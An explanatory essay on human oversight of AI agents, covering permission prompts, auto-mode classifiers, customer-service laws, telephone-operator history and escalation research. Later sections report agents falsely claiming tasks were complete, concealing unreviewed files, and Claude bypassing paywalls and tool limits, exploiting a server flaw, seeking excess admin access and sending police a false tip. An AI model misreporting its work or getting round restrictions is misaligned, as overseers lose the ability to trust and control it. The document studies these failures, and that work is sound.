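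Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of nearly a million individual tool calls, 80 percent appeared to have some safeguard and 73 percent some human involvement. The 73 percent is an upper bound, because Claude also classified these calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, perhaps because a long task has too many steps to approve one by one.

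Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a company's agents behaved like those in the sample and it required human review only for irreversible actions, people would review about 8 calls in every 1,000.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

The main objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also have approved nearly all the prompts if nearly all the commands were safe.

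A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since they missed about five out of six even near the start. They had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells a product that people find more useful when it interrupts them less.

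Still, many real users had avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Inattention makes a gate much less valuable. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of damage, an average of $1 per command. A reviewer who catches every bad command saves that $1, while one who catches 13.6 percent of them saves only 13.6 cents. If reviewing each command takes 50 cents of the reviewer's time, the gate is worth having only in the first case.

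### Fewer gates and automatic screening

One reply to the objection is to have people review fewer actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewing every action produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing the agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome, and giving the reviewer enough context to decide.

Claude Code's users do seem to consider some requests more carefully than others. They rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Attention alone does not explain the difference, because a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. But it suggests that people contribute more when they judge the agent's plan than when they check each step.

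The other reply is to let software screen the actions. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

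The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, which suggests that a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to a good automatic screen, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

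The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that automatic screening is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent evidence that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages or software packages. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

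Screening can also enforce limits on an agent's authority. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. It could do so only because a person had already said what they wanted, and software of this kind cannot decide what an agent should be permitted to do.

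### Why customers might need a person on request

A programmer who uses Claude Code has chosen to work with an agent and can stop it at any time, but a bank's customer may have chosen neither the agent nor its limits. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the people who give an agent its task from the people affected by the results. They argue that those affected need their own ways to find out what happened, dispute it and have it corrected.

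There is also a practical argument, because after a silent failure, such as a refund sent to the wrong account, the customer may be the only person who knows that the money is missing. If the company transfers customers only when its agent recognises a failure, this customer cannot reach a person. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge*, with its rule of four requests, comes close to this policy.

A customer who disputes a decision needs to reach a person who can change it, not one who can only read out the agent's answer. Laws differ on whether they guarantee a conversation, a new decision or only supervision in the background.

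### What the law requires in December 2026

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

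This right covers correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, but not ordinary enquiries about a late parcel. A company cannot easily avoid it by adding a person who simply approves every decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act protects people less directly, by regulating how others supervise the system. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, so most customer-service agents fall outside it. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers can use these powers even when the system has not failed. But the article does not require a person to approve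 every decision, and it gives those affected no right to speak to anyone. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were delayed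 partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The article also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's study supports this criticism, because testers did worse after many prompts, and a warning about automation bias would not change the number of prompts.

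Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service comes closest to the old arrangement of dialling 0 for an operator. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a summary by a certification company, lists service by a person as compulsory. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, transport, telecommunications and banking. Sakho (2026), in *S’ha acabat l’espera al telèfon*, reports that it also limits the use of answering machines and similar systems. Companies must answer 95 percent of customer-service calls in under three minutes, according to Qué!'s *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (2026).

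The Spanish duty does not depend on a failure, so someone with a routine question has the same right to speak to a person as someone whose refund is missing. But getting a quick answer from a person differs from the GDPR's right to contest a decision. The Spanish law came into force on 28 December 2025, and KPMG (2026) notes that companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services.

US federal law gives customers no general right to reach a person in customer service. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans to let customers of banks and other financial companies reach a person by pressing one button, but the plans did not become a rule. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would require businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and to transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request.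 Like the Spanish law, the bill would not require customers to prove that the AI had failed.

California has a narrower rule for food delivery. Since January 2026, delivery platforms have had to offer a human representative when their automated system cannot resolve a customer's problem. This is close to a legal version of the exceptions-only rule, and people can still dispute who decides that the system could not help. The state's privacy regulations are closer to the GDPR. From January 2027, they let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs, though a business can often offer an appeal to a person instead.

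### The cost of a person for everyone who asks

Businesses object that customers will ask for a person when they do not need one. In the earlier example, six people handled the 500 requests a day that the agent could not finish. If one in 19 of the other 9,500 customers asked for a person anyway, those people would have twice as many cases. If one in five did, there would be 2,400 cases a day. At five minutes each, these would take 200 hours, or about 29 people working seven-hour shifts.

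Some of the extra conversations would uncover silent failures. Suppose there are 100 of these a day, each costing $40 if nobody corrects it. If all 100 customers ask for a person, who always fixes the problem, the company avoids $4,000 in losses. That would pay for 1,000 conversations at $4 each. Access on request would pay for itself only if no more than about 9.5 percent of the customers who did not need a person asked for one. If more did, it would have to be justified by customers' rights or by the value they place on talking to someone.

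In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. But the survey measured preferences rather than requests for a person, and it predates most of today's agents. Someone who dislikes AI in general may still accept a correct answer that an AI agent gives in ten seconds. Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski seems to have taken the preference seriously. When the company began recruiting again in 2025, he said customers should know there would always be a person if they wanted one.

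Companies can discourage unnecessary requests by charging for them. In 1974 Cincinnati's telephone company began charging 20 cents for each local directory enquiry beyond the first three in a month. *Effects of response cost on the behavior of a million persons* (McSweeney, 1978) found that local enquiries fell sharply, while long-distance enquiries, which were still free, did not. A similar charge for reaching a person would be unfair to customers whose problem the AI agent had caused, unless the company refunded them.

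Making people ask repeatedly costs a company less, but it favours the persistent over those who most need help. Long queues also favour the persistent, and Spain's three-minute limit is meant to prevent them.

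## The case for automating the exceptions as well

A desk of people who handle exceptions may be temporary. On this view, people handle each kind of exception until a machine can, and a company that deploys AI agents should expect to automate its exceptions too. The telephone's later history supports this, because from the 1970s onwards telephone companies automated most of the work that dial switching had left to operators.

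### Baker's forecast and the end of intercept work

In 1964 the Barnard economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the long decline of the telephone operator might be nearly over. According to Price, she suggested that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" to handle the variety of calls operators took, including credit card calls, directory enquiries, conference calls and long-distance calls from telephone booths. This was a reasonable guess, because dialling had already replaced operators for the uniform calls, and the rest varied widely but all needed someone to listen and reply.

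Engineers automated the operators' work one type of call at a time, not with a single machine, and they often changed the procedure so that the operator's skill was no longer needed.

Intercept, the handling of calls to numbers that are out of service, is a good example. In the system that the Bell System Technical Journal described in 1974, the local exchange sent the dialled number to a central computer. The computer looked it up in a disc file and assembled an announcement from words and phrases recorded on a rotating drum. The caller heard which number they had reached, why it was out of service and what the new number was, if there was one. Hearing the number they had actually dialled also helped people who had misdialled. Anyone who was still confused could stay on the line for an operator.

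Some older exchanges could not send the caller's number, so an operator had to ask for it and key it in. In early 1990 the regional telephone company NYNEX gave this job to a speech recogniser. *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions* (Yashchin and Ortel, 1991) reports that, in a test on 881 recordings of callers who had spoken only digits, the system got 85 percent of single digits right but only 49 percent of whole numbers.

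According to Ortel and Yashchin's *The VOIS project in retrospect* (1993), the system began with 20,000 calls a day and handled about 9 million in three years. That averages only about 8,000 a day, probably because the company was replacing the old exchanges. By 1993 nearly all of those exchanges were gone, and the task had disappeared before the system could do it well.

### Card calls and collect calls

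Credit card calls, collect calls and calls billed to a third number made up about two-thirds of the toll calls that operators handled around 1980. That was more than 4 million calls on an average business day, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), a paper by Bell System engineers on the new Calling Card Service. Customers using the service keyed in a billing number and a personal identification number, and a computer checked both before connecting the call. Callers still got an operator if they had a rotary dial or keyed in nothing for a few seconds.

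The service automated only card calls, but the Bell companies hoped that people would use a card instead of calling collect. Cardholders had agreed in advance to pay, so nobody had to ask for consent on each call.

Collect calls were harder to automate. *More Efficient Call Handling for Operator Assistance Calls*, an AT&T patent from the late 1980s, discusses an earlier proposal in which the caller would record a name and the person called would press a key to accept. Many customers did not have push-button telephones, and all would have had to learn special codes. Callers could also cheat by recording a short message instead of a name. The other person would hear it and refuse the charge, with no operator there to notice.

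The patented system therefore kept the operators but removed their waiting time. One operator took the details and left the call while the telephone rang. If somebody answered, another operator joined with the caller's name already on the screen. If nobody answered, the call took no more of an operator's time.

### AT&T's speech recognition

AT&T had been testing speech recognition for these calls since the mid-1980s. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) describes the resulting system, which asked customers what kind of call they wanted and needed to recognise only five terms: collect, calling card, person-to-person, third number and operator. On a collect call, it recorded the caller's name, rang the other person, played the name and asked for a yes or no.

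In the early trials, about 20 percent of replies contained something besides the expected word, such as background noise or a whole sentence. Engineers responded with "wordspotting", which picked out "collect" from "I'd like to make a collect call please". In later field trials, the system automated about 95 percent of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition. That figure excludes calls the system was never meant to handle, and it does not measure how accurately the system recognised words.

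Wilpon estimated that by the end of 1993 the system would be automating more than a billion calls a year. If the 95 percent rate held at that volume, operators would still have received about 50 million calls a year that the system had failed to complete.

A related AT&T patent, *Automation of Telephone Operator Assistance Calls*, describes how the machine took the place of an operator's console and exchanged the same messages with the switch. The switch already had protection against operators' mistakes, which limited the damage a faulty machine could do to other calls. If the machine received an unfamiliar type of call or could not interpret the caller's response, it signalled the switch to transfer the call to a person. The old trick of recording a message instead of a name still worked, though the patent suggests keeping the recordings as evidence of fraud.

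In March 1992 AT&T said the system would replace up to a third of its operators, or 3,000 to 6,000 people, by December 1994 (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, 1992). Tech Monitor reported that the company would also close 31 offices and cut 200 to 400 management jobs, and that it hoped to offer everyone affected another position. In August 1993 AT&T announced it would cut another 3,000 to 4,000 jobs and close 40 offices (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T to Cut Jobs, Close 40 Operator Offices*, 1993). The 1993 cuts were the second step of the same consolidation, so adding the two ranges could count some jobs twice. Both ranges were plans and do not show how many operators eventually left.

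### How far operator numbers fell

The published counts fell steeply but do not form a consistent series. The 1979 and 1992 figures below come from the Bell System's engineers and press reports, and the others come from Price.

| Date | Operators | Employers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | about 178,000 | not specified |
| Mid-century | about 342,000 | not specified |
| 1960 | under 250,000 | not specified |
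| 1979 | about 60,000 | Bell System, toll and assistance calls only |
| 1984 | 40,000 | not specified |
| 1992 | 18,000 | AT&T only |
| About 2019 | 1,460 | telecommunications industry only |

A drop from 342,000 operators to 1,460, or more than 99 percent, may overstate the decline, because the latest figure leaves out operators in other industries and the mid-century figure may include them. AT&T's 18,000 operators in 1992 also cannot be compared with the 40,000 in 1984, because the Bell System broke up that year and the local companies had their own operators.

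Even so, the decline is much too large for differences in coverage to explain, and most of it probably came before AT&T's speech recogniser. The table also shows that a workforce can grow while its work is being automated. Operator numbers nearly doubled between 1920 and mid-century, while dial exchanges were spreading, because people made so many more calls.

### Escalation to a stronger model

A company using AI agents can run most tasks on a cheap model and pass the difficult ones to a stronger, more expensive model instead of sending them straight to a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when the cheap model should stop partway through a task and hand it over.

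While the model writes, software records a signal of its uncertainty at every step, such as how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. A model can be confidently wrong, so the developer first runs it on tasks with known answers and compares the signals from successful and failed attempts. The software uses this comparison, rather than the signal alone, to update the estimated chance of success, p, at every step. Suppose the model usually succeeds 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is half as common in successes as in failures, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, and p falls to 43 percent.

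It then compares two costs. Let r be the stronger model's chance of being right, c the cost of escalating, w the cost of a wrong answer, k the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. Escalating is cheaper when

p < r − c/w + n × k/w.

Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps with r = 0.9, c = 0.15, w = 1 and k = 0.002. The threshold is then 0.828 after the first step and 0.75 at the end of a task. Since the cheap model starts with a 60 percent chance of success, using this rule means giving up on 62 percent of tasks after one step, when there is hardly any evidence.

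The mistake is to ignore the value of waiting. Another step costs only 0.002 and may show that the attempt is going well. Shaikh therefore works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the software compares the cost of escalating immediately with the cost of taking one more step and then choosing the best action. With this method, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75. In the simulation, this policy escalated 40 percent of tasks instead of 68 percent, and accuracy rose from 93.4 to 96.0 percent.

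Confident errors make any such rule less reliable. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failing attempts show the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell by almost ten points and the model escalated less often.

Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The models were two small versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. The smaller one solved 62.3 percent of the tasks alone. With escalation, the pair solved 74.7 percent and generated about as much text in total as the smaller model did alone, because it abandoned many bad attempts early. The comparison would be less favorable on cost, since text from the larger model is more expensive to produce.

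The same test gives evidence that models share errors. The larger model solved 80.9 percent of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller model failed, or 56 percent. Of the 160 tasks that the smaller model solved, the larger one failed only about 6. A company that went by the larger model's overall score would therefore overestimate how many of the smaller model's failures it could rescue. The 43 tasks that both models failed would still have had to go to a person or to a better model.

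### The cost of taking over another model's work

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model continues another's unfinished work. They used 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on each solution. They took a cheap model and a strong one from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI.

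The cheap model worked for a set number of steps before the strong one took over. The researchers tried seven switching points, the latest at the median length of the cheap model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The strong model always inherited the edited files, along with either the full record of the earlier work, a summary of it or no record. For comparison, the researchers calculated the cost of discarding everything and having the strong model start again.

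These are the averages for tasks that the cheap model had not finished when the switch came:

| Arrangement | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Handoff with full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Handoff with cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
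| Handoff with edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong model starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Escalating a task with the cheap model's full record recovered less than half of the strong model's advantage in both the Claude and GPT families. For Claude, it was also the most expensive option. Having the strong model start again cost 71 cents less per task, including the discarded work, and solved ten percentage points more of the tasks. Much of the extra expense came from the long record, which made each of the strong model's steps cost 2.2 times as much as it did with a summary from the cheap model. For GPT, escalating with the full record cost less than using the strong model throughout.

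Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points, whether or not the cheap model was failing, and it would have solved about 60 percent of these tasks by itself. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by changing models midway better than it measures how well a strong model rescues real failures. The researchers also combined existing runs, so they assumed that starting again would succeed as often as using the strong model alone.

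When the strong model started a task and the cheap one finished it, providing the full record improved results and lowered the cost. The Claude pair solved 65.6 percent of tasks at $0.51 each with the full record, and 60.9 percent at $0.59 each without it. For some work, a company might do better to use its best model at the start than to reserve it for exceptions.

The penalty also depends on the task. In tests where the user's requirements arrived over several messages, escalation within the Claude pair recovered 86 percent of the strong model's advantage, because the strong model was the first to see the complete request. These tests are more like a customer explaining a problem bit by bit than like a software bug. In web research, the GPT pair recovered 96 percent, but escalating cost more than starting again.

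### The work that stayed with people longest

Operators handled directory enquiries for longer than collect calls because a caller may ask for any name in the directory, while someone receiving a collect call only has to say yes or no. Rabiner's *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications* (1997) reported that systems could recognise the city a caller wanted, which gave the operator fewer listings to search. Picking one name out of as many as a million was not yet practical, because too many names sounded alike.

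People also kept handling emergencies. AT&T's largest union, the Communications Workers of America, objected to the speech recogniser partly because operators had recently given first-aid instructions to parents of choking babies. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* reported in 1992 that a manager replied that people in a crisis were far more likely to dial 911 or their local operator. He added that a caller who said "operator", or something the computer could not understand, would still reach a person. If he was right about 911, most emergency calls had already moved to other people, not to a machine.

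In all of these calls, the caller might say almost anything. This is much less of an obstacle for a language model than it was for a machine that recognized five terms. The argument that people will handle exceptions only temporarily is therefore stronger for AI agents than it was for telephones, at least where the only problem is ability.

The case for automating the exceptions is weaker where they need someone's consent or authority. AT&T's machine took over asking people whether they would pay for a collect call, but they still had to agree. Likewise, upgrading an AI agent to a stronger model does not give the agent a manager's authority or accountability, or satisfy a law that entitles customers to deal with a person.

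Suppose a company's agent passes 500 exceptions a day to people, 400 because they are too hard for it and 100 because the company reserves them for people. If a stronger model solves 56 percent of the hard ones, as in Shaikh's test, people receive 276 cases a day, and the reserved share rises from 20 to 36 percent. A model that solved every hard case would still leave the 100 reserved ones. If cheaper service doubled the number of requests, as cheaper calls multiplied telephone traffic, the 276 cases would become 552, slightly more than the company had at the start.

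## Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

A telephone caller usually knew when a call had not gone through and could ask an operator for help. Under the exceptions-only rule, an AI agent has to notice its own failure before a person gets involved.

Escalation can fail in three ways. An agent may overestimate its chance of being right and act when it should escalate. It may get a task wrong and report success, which is a silent failure. Or it may meet an obstacle, such as a missing permission, and work around it when it should stop and ask. These problems need different remedies, since an agent that judged its own accuracy perfectly could still work around a missing permission.

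### When models choose to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost rule, also tested how language models decide whether to escalate. They asked eight models, two from each of four families, to predict decisions that people had already made: whether a hotel guest canceled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of decisions, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was a secondary check.

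Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700, and predicted what the person had decided. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate.

The hints let the researchers compare how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy, usually with 250 cases per condition. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and worked out the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Above that level, the model mostly acted.

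| Model | Accuracy at which it switched to acting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of the cases even if it were certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the study did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But a company that changes models and keeps the same instructions can end up with a threshold that doesn't suit its costs. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold should be 90 percent, which is about where GPT-5-nano's is. GPT-5-mini would often act when it was only 60 percent likely to be right, at an expected cost four times that of a review.

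Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was much less cautious than its smaller counterpart. All six models that took the self-driving questions escalated at least 68 percent of these moral dilemmas, including models that were quick to act elsewhere.

### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints to measure the models' estimates of their own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30 percent of loan cases both without a hint and with a hint that puts the accuracy at 90 percent, they infer that its own estimate is also 90 percent. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. Their average estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent.

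GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78 percent. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Lowering every estimate by a fixed amount would increase the error on those loan cases.

The measure is indirect, because it assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of difficulty as it would to a stated accuracy. Its advantage is that it is based on what the models did, which may differ from the confidence they would state if asked. Mixtral 8x7B, for instance, had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was one of the two models most prone to escalate.

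### Teaching a model the cost rule

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75 percent. They also let the models reason at greater length before deciding. These are the shares of decisions to act or escalate that followed the cost rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
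| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen much without the other. With more reasoning alone, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. Together, the two changes raised Qwen's score by almost 17 points and GPT-5-mini's by 22, though GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

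Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked better still. The examples showed the smaller Qwen model how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare that with the cost of escalating. After training on hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, the model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

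This near-perfect score relied on the hint. Without it, the model chose correctly in only about 84 percent of hotel and loan cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used accuracy figures it had made up, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

Even 84 percent overstates how well the model decides when to escalate, because some of the tests did not require an accurate estimate. The tests treated an error as 2 to 50 times as bad as escalating. At 50 times, the threshold for acting is 98 percent, so any estimate between 75 and 85 percent leads to escalation. At 2 times, the threshold is 50 percent, so any estimate in that range leads to action. A made-up estimate does the most harm when it is close to the threshold, as it is at 4 times, where the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time and random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

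A model can therefore learn the cost rule quite easily, but applying it requires an accurate estimate for each case, which a company rarely has. Shaikh also leaves open whether current models' uncertainty signals are accurate enough for this. The eight models were small or mid-range, and each decision had two possible answers and fixed costs. Stronger models may judge themselves better, but a refund dispute can go wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no prediction.

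### False reports of success

AI customer-service agents often claim to have done things they have not done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 published runs of τ²-Bench, which tests agents in a simulated airline, shop and telephone company. After each run, the benchmark compares the company's database with the correct result, so it shows whether the agent completed the task, regardless of what it told the customer.

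In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, or 36 percent, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed an action, such as a refund. In 753, it admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer over or asked whether to go on. In the other 361, the message was unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 runs matched the results 91.5 percent of the time.

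If the 500 daily failures in the earlier staffing example split the same way, about 180 would be silent. Staff would receive at most 320, and the company would seem to need fewer people than it actually did.

False success accounted for 13 percent of failures with GPT-5.2 but 79 percent with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

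False success also seemed to be less common among failures when the customer could see the result. It made up 45 to 48 percent of failures at the airline and the shop but only 3 percent at the telephone company, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. That customer was much like the old telephone caller, who could hear that a call had failed. Advani treats the effect of the customer's view as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one company of this kind and the 3 percent amounts to 15 runs.

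Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated shopping, payment and other personal apps. The agents record success or failure in a database, so the count of false successes does not depend on how they phrase their messages. Of 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded result, the agents had marked 1,425, or 76 percent, as successes. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the share may be lower for current ones.

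Newer models still make false reports, at least on long and tedious work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing sets of files. The jobs included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough to fit together in every model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

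In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in only about one in five. The agent's own record showed which files it had opened, so it had the information for an accurate report. Better estimates of confidence would not obviously fix this misreporting.

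The false reports also hid mistakes. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents missed 58.2 percent of them in reviews they falsely called complete, compared with 32.4 percent in reviews where they opened every file. Agents missed the most, 76.8 percent, in reviews where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reviews at least knew that someone had to look further.

More capable models were no more open about incomplete work. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate experiment, agents that had to divide the work among helper agents opened more files. When they missed some, they did not disclose this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

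Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who reads only the report cannot tell what the agent did. They did not test this explanation. They also chose large, complicated sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their percentages do not apply to every task.

### Tests of correct transfers

Several benchmarks now measure whether an agent involves a person at the right time. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes 132 customer-service cases, each with a written policy, and in 34 of them the agent must escalate. An agent that never escalated could get up to 74 percent of the cases right, so a good overall score is weak evidence that an agent escalates when it should.

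An agent could pass a test that counted only missed transfers by transferring everyone. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs that check agents' replies, includes a check that fails an agent for either missing a needed transfer or making an unneeded one. Giving customers a telephone number to call does not count as a transfer.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that an agent asks a person during a task. Each task contains obstacles that a simulated colleague can resolve if the agent asks about them. The score combines precision, the share of questions that address a real obstacle, with recall, the share of obstacles that the questions resolve. If a task has four obstacles, an agent that asks two relevant questions and resolves two obstacles has 100 percent precision and 50 percent recall, for a combined score of 67.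 An agent that resolves all four obstacles but asks 20 questions, only four of which are relevant, has 20 percent precision and 100 percent recall, for a score of 33.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right kind of help, with precision and recall above 90 percent for its handoffs. Recognising what help a customer needs is more like the way telephone companies sorted calls by type than like detecting a failure. An agent can do it well and still not notice that a refund did not go through.

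*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) judges an agent's work with questions that include "appropriately transferred" as a possible outcome, alongside success and failure. A separate question covers whether the agent claimed to have done something it had not.

### Agents that work around obstacles

An agent may also recognise that something is blocking it and work around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. In other cases it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal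 impact.

A fee or an access token often marks the limit of what an agent may do without asking. Under the exceptions-only rule, reaching that limit should create an exception, but an agent, unlike a telephone switch, may improvise another way in, and then it never reports one. If it also returns the right answer, checking the answer won't reveal the problem.

Companies want agents to show some persistence. If a web page fails to load, an agent should probably try again or look for the information elsewhere before it asks a person for help. But a broken link and a deliberate restriction can both look like a failed request, so developers have to make clear which obstacles the agent may work around.

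*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. Nobody learned of them through an escalation. In one case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during a test, about an unsolved murder, and *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that two months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

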